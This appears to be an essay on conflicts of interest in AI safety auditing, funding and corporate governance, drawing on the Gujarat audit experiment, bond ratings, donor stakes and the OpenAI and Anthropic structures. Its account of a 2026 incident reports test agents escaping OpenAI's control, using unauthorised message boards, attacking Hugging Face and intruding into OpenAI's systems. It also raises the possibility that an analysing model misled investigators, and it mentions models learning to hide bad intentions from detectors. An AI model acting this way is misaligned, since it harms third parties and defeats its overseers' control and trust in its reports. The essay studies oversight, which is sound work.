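If Priya hopes for repeat business, she has a further reason to be gentle. If each annual audit earns her firm $1 million in profit and the client renews each year with probability r, the client is worth 1/(1 − r) million dollars to the firm on average. If gentle reports lead to renewal 90 per cent of the time and harsh ones 50 per cent of the time, a gentle auditor can expect $10 million and a harsh one $2 million. Even if no auditor makes this calculation, harsh firms will lose clients and shrink.

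Personal investments can also compromise a researcher's independence. A researcher with 10,000 Anthropic shares, worth $1.26 million at the price on 4 December 2026, would lose $63,000 if her findings pushed the price down by 5 per cent. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a similar interest, even if she doesn't own shares yet.

Bias can arise even if every auditor resists these pressures, because the developer can choose the most lenient one. This is similar to the unilateralist's curse, where the most extreme judgement decides the outcome. Suppose auditors' risk estimates are normally distributed around the true risk. If a developer picks the most lenient of five auditors, the report will understate the risk by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and by 1.87 if it picks from twenty.

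### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's regulator over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

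The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new audit system. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

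The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI, where some findings are much easier to check than others. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a server, but it can't measure the chance that developers will lose control of their models, so an auditor who understates that chance is unlikely to be caught. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign, and random assignment changes less if only three organisations can assess a frontier model.

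### Drug trials and bond ratings

In medicine, sponsors seem to influence studies mainly through their design and reporting. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without manufacturers' sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would.

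The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks and were better at hiding from participants and doctors who was getting which treatment. But a sponsor can pass those checks and still compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The review doesn't prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because manufacturers may prefer to test products that already look promising.

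This applies best to research in which a developer pays to test its own models or safety methods. A developer could make its new monitoring system look good by comparing it with a poor one, even if the researchers ran the comparison perfectly. It applies less well to the theoretical work that foundations pay for, where the sponsor has no product being tested.

Bond ratings are closer to a paid audit, because the company that wants a good rating usually pays for it. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

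While only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, because its ratings rose. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a difference in the bonds themselves can't explain the result.

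AI auditors who depend on clients' fees may face more pressure to please them than credit rating agencies did. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so a rating agency can survive the loss of one client. An auditor of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients. Rating agencies also have some reason to protect their reputations, because investors who rely on a bad rating eventually see the bond default. AI auditors may have less reason to do so, because a risk they missed may never cause a catastrophe, or may cause only one.

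### Six days at OpenAI

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms.

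OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. Donors covered the rest of the cost, since both organisations rely mainly on donations. Redwood's largest known grants come from Coefficient Giving, so TNW objects that a grantee carried out part of the closest thing yet to an independent audit of a developer's worst incident.

That is a different problem from depending on OpenAI. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI. They had invested in its rival Anthropic, and the nonprofit that now holds this stake could gain if an investigation embarrassed OpenAI. Any bias from the donors would therefore probably make the investigators too harsh on OpenAI, but the published terms give more reason to worry that they would be too lenient.

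#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI first agreed to let the investigators visit its premises for two days at the end of July. It supplied about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of this selection in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. By the last visit they had another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. OpenAI had chosen these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

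The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it responded to criticism of its data by providing more, which METR says made the investigation much deeper. But OpenAI could have refused, and the investigators would then have had to publish what they had or nothing.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The table compares this with the access the investigators got.

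| Access METR wants | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 per cent of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope |

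OpenAI said it had locked the research model away after the incident, even from its own researchers. That may have been sensible for safety, but it also stopped outsiders from checking how the model would behave in a similar situation.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, to analyse it. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, if OpenAI had been willing to share its transcripts with a competitor.

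#### What they could ask and publish

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. None covered whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned fixes would work.

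METR and Redwood were free to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed some context about the main model's training and use. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. To protect themselves, they stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it.

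In a footnote, METR admits that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators also worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This is the same pressure as the hope of repeat business, except that METR hopes for more access instead of another fee.

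A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after severe incidents.

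OpenAI gains credibility from the arrangement. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so the two reports don't deserve the same degree of trust. Still, with no law requiring an outside investigation, the alternative to a restricted one was probably none at all, and the public would then have known less about how the agents worked together.

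### What each separation rule leaves in place

Because METR refuses payment from developers, a developer can't cut its income by taking business elsewhere, which is the danger that bond ratings show most clearly. The policy still allows free model use. METR could close that gap by buying the $400,000 worth with donors' money, but this would not give it any more power over questions, data or publication. The policy also can't stop a developer from cutting off METR's access.

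According to Manifund, Astralis Foundation takes no money from governments, major AI companies or their employees, or political parties active in AI policy. The groups it funds therefore don't have to worry that a critical report on Anthropic will upset an Anthropic engineer who helps pay their salaries. Astralis is looking into funding oversight of AI companies, where this independence would be especially valuable.

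Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors. A donor who has never worked in AI may own many Anthropic or Nvidia shares and so have the same interest as an employee. Astralis also can't easily stop its grantees from hoping for jobs at the companies they study. The rule is also becoming more expensive, since Anthropic's employees may soon be among the largest donors to AI safety.

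#### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and receives shares in return. In October 2026 it announced that it would by default pass these shares directly to a charity that buys mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient wants its AI policy work to be credibly independent, so neither it nor Good Ventures should keep a financial interest in the companies it backs. Manifund notes that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

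One advantage of choosing the Against Malaria Foundation is that it does no AI policy work, so it doesn't matter much if it wants the companies to prosper.

But Coefficient already gives the charity a lot of money, including $212 million of a $276 million grant in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) then announced another $2 billion for malaria work that GiveWell recommends. If the charity earns $300 million from the shares and Coefficient gives it $100 million less as a result, Good Ventures has in effect kept a third of their value, which is crowding out again.

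The fraction may be small. The Against Malaria Foundation says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so it could use both the shares and the grants. Coefficient could remove most of the remaining doubt by promising to ignore income from the shares when it decides on malaria grants. Even if Good Ventures did save money, it would have more to give away, and Tuna and Moskovitz would have no more to spend on themselves.

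The rule applies to the companies Coefficient invests in, but not to Tuna and Moskovitz's older Anthropic stake, which Forbes India put at about $500 million in November 2025. It also doesn't address the risk that Coefficient's staff will judge a company too kindly because they chose it.

Future donations could matter more than shares. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI philanthropy. A foundation that hopes to advise Anthropic's shareholders has a reason not to offend them, even if it owns no shares. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

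Personal ties complicate this reply. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. The article also discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. The disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust the article, but Transformer still depends on the foundation it is writing about.

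### Who will hire the auditors

Outside audits may soon become routine, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that President Trump and AI executives agreed in September 2026 on a framework under which outside auditors would assess the safety risks of AI models. The framework is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can look for another auditor or stop taking part.

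A law can require an audit without making the auditor independent. If a law such as Illinois SB 315 requires an audit but lets the developer hire the auditor, it recreates the system that failed in Gujarat. Plants there hired their own auditors, and the regulator had a badly wrong picture of the pollution even though it received audits from every plant.

California's approach is a registry of auditors, which can help the state keep out unqualified firms and remove those that break the rules. A registry doesn't by itself change who pays, and a long list gives a developer more chances to find a lenient auditor. It would do much more good if the state used it to assign auditors at random.

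In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see far more than visitors who come for six days. They might notice a problem before it became an incident, and a developer would find it harder to limit their access to a particular fortnight. But they would work every day beside the people they were assessing, under a promise the company could withdraw. The arrangement would be stronger if an outside body chose the evaluators, paid their salaries and fixed their terms in advance, so that the company couldn't remove an evaluator for writing a harsh report.

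A central pool on the Gujarat model would not be expensive by developers' standards. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year, an audit costs $8 million, and a second team repeats one audit in five. The six audits cost $48 million and the repeats $9.6 million on average, which leaves $2.4 million to run the pool. It would be harder to find enough auditors and someone neutral to assign them. A government agency could assign them, but some governments have their own reasons to want AI adopted quickly.

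Auditors need more independence when their findings have greater consequences. The Business Times describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which the American government could block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an auditor's finding could keep a product off the market, the developer would gain far more from a lenient auditor than from a cheaper one.

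### The charge against donor-funded policy groups

Donors also pay for people who advise legislators. Brendan Bordelon's 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that such groups drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that the rules they favoured could protect the leading developers from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear.

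These critics make two separate charges, that donors profit from the policies and that they have too much influence over them.

The charge that donors could profit from safety rules has some basis. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.04 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A donor with shares in the larger company could gain from the rule. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI.

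Legislators can avoid most of this effect by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some policies that donors support, such as Tallinn's speed limits and off-switches, would also probably hurt their own investments. Investors interested mainly in profit would be unlikely to fund campaigns to slow down companies they own. Some rules could still happen to favour Anthropic over its competitors, so it helps when donors give up their shares.

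Giving up shares does not answer the charge of influence, because a donor with no financial interest can still fund the experts who agree with her and turn down those who don't. Legislators may then mistake her opinion for a consensus. Smith reports Berger's defence that governments move too slowly to build guardrails for AI and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". This is a good argument for having someone other than the developers pay for policy advice, but a weaker one for having so much of the money come from one couple.

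Without donor-funded groups, legislators would probably depend more on the developers' lobbyists, whose financial interest is much more obvious. Legislators can also reject a donor-funded fellow's advice, and can do so more easily if they know who pays her. But even if they know the funder's name, they don't know which experts never got a grant. To find out, they would need advisers paid by donors who disagree with one another, or by the legislature.

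## When AI safety work suits a charity and when it suits a company

Whether AI safety work suits a charity or a company depends largely on whether the people who benefit from it will pay for it, and partly on whether they can tell good work from bad. A company can sell a bank software that stops an AI agent from leaking the bank's data, but advice on AI policy needs donors because hardly anybody else will pay for it.

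### Why people trust charities with work they can't check

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits tend to arise where buyers can't judge what they are paying for. Somebody who pays to feed a stranger abroad never sees the meal, so a company could send less food and keep the difference. A nonprofit can't pay any surplus out to owners, so its managers gain less by cheating.

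In Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), a founder who chooses nonprofit status commits herself to weaker profit incentives, because she can enjoy a surplus only as perks. Suppose the head of a testing organisation could save $1 million by running fewer tests, without any reader of her report noticing. If she owned a company, she would keep the $1 million. If she ran a charity, she could spend it on a nicer office and more assistants, which might be worth $300,000 to her. If avoiding shoddy work is worth $500,000 to her, she would cut the tests at the company but not at the charity.

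Weak incentives also make charities less careful with money. Suppose cutting $1 million of waste takes effort that the person in charge would pay $500,000 to avoid. A company's owner would still do it because she keeps the savings, but a charity's director would not.

Nursing homes offer a rough test, since residents and their families often can't judge the care. Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in 2009. All statistically significant differences in quality favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The homes weren't randomly assigned to be nonprofit or for-profit, so some of the gap may come from differences in residents or income.

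Hansmann's argument fits safety tests that donors pay for. A donor to METR can't easily check how hard METR looked for signs that developers are losing control of their agents. The argument fits less well when the developer pays, because the developer often understands the test better than anyone and may want a lenient one. A charity has no owners who profit from skimping, but if it depends on a developer's fees, it still has a reason to keep the developer happy. A developer might prefer to hire a charity, because the public would find its approval more convincing.

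### How much of the benefit a seller can capture

Suppose a safety project costs $3 million and is worth $20 million to the public. A company that can charge for only 5 per cent of that benefit earns $1 million and loses $2 million. If it can capture 30 per cent, it earns $6 million and makes a profit of $3 million. With c as the share captured, its profit in millions is

20c − 3,

so it breaks even at 15 per cent.

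The project is worth $17 million more than it costs in both cases, but investors will fund it only in the second. In the first case, a charity with the same sales needs a $2 million grant, so each donated dollar brings $10 of public benefit. In the second case, where the project captures 30 per cent, a donor's money probably replaces an investor's.

Nobody has measured these shares for AI safety work, but some kinds are clearly easier to sell than others. Security tools are probably the easiest, because the buyer gets much of the protection and can't use the tool without paying. Interpretability software, which helps people examine what happens inside a model, can also sell well if it helps customers fix or improve their models, though they may care more about the improvement than about safety.

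Evaluation services partly suit a company and partly suit a charity. A developer will pay for a test if its customers or insurers demand one, if an audit law requires one, or if the test helps it find faults. But when a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with the developer.

Open research is a public good, so it captures very little. Policy analysis captures less still, unless an interested company pays for it.

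A testing company can lose money by issuing a warning that its customers dislike. If it spends $3 million to show that a client's model is dangerous, and the client then cancels contracts worth $4 million in profit, the company is $7 million worse off, even though the public may have gained $20 million from the warning.

### Four forms and what they allow

The table describes typical cases. Its last two columns overlap because a public benefit corporation is a legal form and venture capital is a source of money.

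| | Charity on grants | Charity charging fees | Public benefit corporation | Venture-backed company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Redwood Research | Epoch AI | Apollo Research | Goodfire, Irregular |
| Capital | Gifts | Gifts and fees | Shares, sales and sometimes grants | Shares and sales |
| Pay | Salary | Salary | Salary and shares | Salary and shares |
| Speed | Depends on grant decisions | Can spend fees at once | Quick once it has raised money | Quick, with pressure to grow |
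| Publication | Usually open | Open, except for some client work | Partly open | Often limited to protect the product |
| Control | A board with no owners | A board with no owners | Directors, usually chosen by shareholders | Founders and investors |
| If mission and revenue conflict | Can choose the mission, but may lose a donor | Can choose the mission, but may lose a client | Directors may choose the mission | Investors usually push for revenue |

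Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36.6 million in 2025, so Redwood can take on work that nobody would buy. Epoch AI gets some income from client fees, which donors don't control, but in October 2026 it still listed $22.7 million from the same foundation.

Apollo Research tests frontier models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It used to be a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal duties for others. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it expected demand for its tests to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). It is also building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. It sold shares to investors led by the venture firm 50Y but did not publish the total raised. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and its governance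 work.

Before Apollo converted from a charity to a company, donors had paid for some of its work. A charity can't simply give its assets to a company with private owners, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the resulting intellectual property and then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. This protects the charity's money, but a market price reflects only what the work is worth to a buyer. If a method is worth $20 million to the public and $1 million to a buyer, a fair market price is about $1 million. The public loses little from the sale if the method is already published, but much more if the company later stops sharing it.

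Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, has raised about $207 million in three rounds since 2024. The latest round brought in $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the second round, so a frontier developer owns part of a company whose tools could help outsiders examine that developer's models.

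Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks and looks for ways to defend them. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of funding, led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Its work is easier to sell than Redwood's because developers want to protect their systems from attack.

Some organisations choose a legal form partly to satisfy a funder. Luthien, a small nonprofit that wants to sell safety products for coding agents, decided to become a for-profit company partly because its start-up accelerator, Seldon Lab, accepts only for-profits. It also found grants too slow and was still waiting for tax-deductible status.

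### What companies do better, and what they put at risk

The usual reason to form a company is to raise money for growth. Investors can fund several years of losses if they expect large sales later. This advantage has shrunk. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was larger than Goodfire's biggest funding round. But few charities get grants that large, and an organisation that Coefficient turns down may still find an investor.

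A company can also offer its staff shares. These help Goodfire compete with frontier developers for researchers, since 0.2 per cent of the company is worth $2.5 million on paper at its latest valuation. A charity can still pay high salaries if a donor is willing, as Resolution has shown. Unlike a charity's salary, shares give researchers a reason to avoid findings that would hurt sales.

Selling safety tools may help them reach more people. A company will adapt its software to a customer's systems, help when it breaks and improve it, while a researcher may move on once the paper is published. A charity can also support users, as Redwood does when it advises developers, but it needs more grant money to serve more of them, whereas a company can fund growth from sales.

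Selling to many customers can also make an organisation less dependent on donors. But a young company that spends more than it earns depends on its next funding round, just as a charity depends on its next grant renewal. If the company sells only to frontier developers, it has few possible customers, as those developers' auditors do.

Developers that buy safety tests also influence which questions get studied, as they do when they hire auditors. Apollo plans to reduce its dependence on developers by selling tools to businesses that use AI agents, starting with the most advanced users. These customers have a stronger interest than the developer in finding faults in its model, but they will probably care more about failures in their own businesses than about catastrophes that affect everybody.

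A company can drift from its mission even if everyone in it is sincere. Suppose Apollo could take on one of two projects, each costing $3 million. The first is worth $20 million to the public, and Apollo can capture 20 per cent of that as revenue, for a profit of $1 million. The second is worth $8 million to the public, but Apollo can capture 75 per cent, for a profit of $3 million. If Apollo chooses the more profitable project, the public loses $12 million of benefit. After several such choices, Apollo would have the staff and customers of a software business.

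Goodfire's valuation adds to this pressure. For investors to triple their money, the company must grow to be worth $3.75 billion. If buyers value it at ten times yearly revenue, it needs sales of $375 million a year, about two thirds of what the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. Safety researchers can't spend that much on interpretability software, so Goodfire will have to sell mainly to people who want better AI products.

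Better products are not always safer. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a debate over the company's use of interpretability to train models as well as examine them. The worry is that a model trained against a tool that detects bad intentions may learn to hide them. Such tools may also help developers make models more capable. In Goodfire's defence, understanding a model better can help people remove dangerous behaviour, and research by charities can increase capabilities too. Safety researchers can reduce the risk of models hiding bad intentions by keeping some detection tools out of training, but only if developers don't train against them anyway.

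Companies also have a reason to keep their methods secret, because competitors could copy them. Charities sometimes keep secrets too, as METR and Redwood did when OpenAI removed material from their report. Apollo has stayed outspoken so far. In 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told a US Senate hearing that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. This is encouraging, but Apollo sells monitoring tools, so the warning also helps its business. A warning that lost Apollo a major customer would be a better test of its willingness to speak out.

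Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, was the first mission director. If the board grows to six, it will reserve a second seat for a mission director. Mission directors can raise concerns, but they can't win a vote without support from other board members.

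### Investors who also want safety

Philanthropic investors can finance companies that ordinary investors would refuse. If the $3 million project captures 12 per cent of its $20 million benefit, it returns $2.4 million, so an investor who wants a profit would not fund it. A philanthropic investor gets $20 million of public benefit for a loss of $0.6 million, and can use the $2.4 million again.

Halcyon Futures makes grants as a nonprofit and invests through a linked venture fund, Halcyon Ventures, so it can give founders a grant while they decide what to build, then buy shares if they start a company. Manifund reports that Halcyon Futures also backs the Alignment Project. The grantmaker Macroscopic bought shares in Apollo in the same funding round as Juniper Ventures, which also invested in Goodfire. Coefficient Giving makes such investments too, but by default passes the shares to a malaria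 charity.

If a fund gets back 60 cents of each dollar on average and reinvests that money, $1 million can eventually pay for $2.5 million of investments, by the same arithmetic as Lightcone Commons' direct grants. But the average may depend on one or two big successes. A fund with ten investments could easily have no big successes, in which case its investments would in effect be grants.

The companies most likely to return a philanthropist's money are also the ones that need it least. Apollo had more offers than it could accept, so Macroscopic's investment may have crowded out another investor's. Macroscopic could still do good by being a more patient shareholder, but that depends on the rights attached to its shares. A small investor with no board seat can do little if the founders or a larger investor want to drop safety research.

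### OpenAI's three steps away from a charity

OpenAI has tested how far a nonprofit can keep control of a business that needs enormous amounts of capital. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. It had no shareholders to press for profit, but donors could not supply enough money for the computing it wanted.

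In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that investors could buy into but the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The arrangement was meant to attract capital without giving investors unlimited profits from a technology that might transform the economy.

The nonprofit's board first seriously tested its power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees, many of whom held valuable equity, threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. The directors could legally dismiss him, but they couldn't make employees stay without him.

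#### Did the guardians make things worse?

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warn that directors who guard a company's mission may hurt both investors and the mission, because they answer to nobody and have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Critics usually expect such directors to do too little.

Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Independent directors had the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would end sales by its Israeli licensee, which led to boycotts and prompted several American states to sell their Unilever investments. Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

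Two cases are not many, and Fried acknowledges serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. It is also hard to know what would have happened at OpenAI if the board had done nothing, since safety researchers might have left anyway. But the crisis shows that formal control is weak when staff and investors can move to a rival, and that a board needs their support before such a fight begins.

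#### What the attorneys general changed

In 2024, OpenAI proposed to convert its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said a conventional structure would be easier to understand and would help the company raise capital and buy other companies. Opponents, including former employees and academics, feared that investors would gain control and that the nonprofit would receive too little for giving up its powers and its claim on profits above the cap.

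Suppose the cap had limited investors to $1 trillion in total, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion under the new arrangement, which gives it a 26 per cent stake with no cap. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from the stake. On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with the cap once payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. The new arrangement therefore gives it more if OpenAI does moderately well and less if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would reduce the shortfall.

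The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, so they could stop or delay the company's restructuring plan. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists three concerns: putting safety before profit, keeping the nonprofit in control, and treating the nonprofit fairly. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead that October.

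The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses and removes all the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director.

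OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission. Senior company staff must be available to meet officials every quarter, and OpenAI pays for any experts the state needs to review such a change. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent. No regulator oversees an ordinary public benefit corporation's mission in this way.

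The main weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards. The agreement required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. The others must treat OpenAI as a company on some questions and as a charity on others, and they get annual training on how to do it. They also have to recognise which questions concern safety, because if they treat a new product's launch as purely commercial, they may weigh shareholders' interests.

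Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try, but its failure also supports his conclusion. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried says the new directors are hardly more constrained than the old ones, although he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. He thinks the company may ask the attorneys general to relax the structure if it puts off investors when OpenAI lists its shares.

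### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that this gives its board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue directors for putting safety first, but the public can't sue to make them do so. Under Delaware law, investors who hold at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the balance between profit and mission. At the price on 4 December, that was about 16,000 Anthropic shares. A safety donor could afford them, but would have trouble proving that directors struck the wrong balance.

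Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to be accountable to more than its investors. In 2023 the company therefore created a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares. The trust would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. According to TIME, it would be able to elect three of five directors from November 2024. But the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026. For more than a year, therefore, the trust had less influence than its formal powers implied.

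Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything investors disliked, and criticised Anthropic for keeping the details private. Fried saw the investors' power as an advantage, because trustees who can lose their jobs will avoid reckless decisions. Both may be right, since the same threat that prevents reckless decisions may also stop the trustees from doing enough for the public.

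Since the listing, power has shifted from investors to the founders. The trust elects four of seven directors. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Abolishing the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the special share counts in that vote, the founders could abolish the trust without any other shareholder's support.

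Outside investors can therefore no longer remove the trust alone, and any one founder can block its removal. But the seven founders left OpenAI together, have worked closely ever since and each held more than $20 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing, so they are more likely to agree with one another than seven independent people would be. Seven independent people who each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to abolish the trust would all agree only 21 per cent of the time. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety.

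The trust also has no direct power over a model's release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei and has to act through the directors it elects. If those directors approve a release that the trustees think is dangerous, the trustees can replace them, but by then the model may be in use.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
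| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Financial interest in the company | About 26 per cent in October 2025 | None |
| Power over a model's release | Its safety committee can stop it | Only through directors |
| Who can end its control | Its own board, after notifying California | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders |
| State supervision of the mission | Delaware and California | None comparable |

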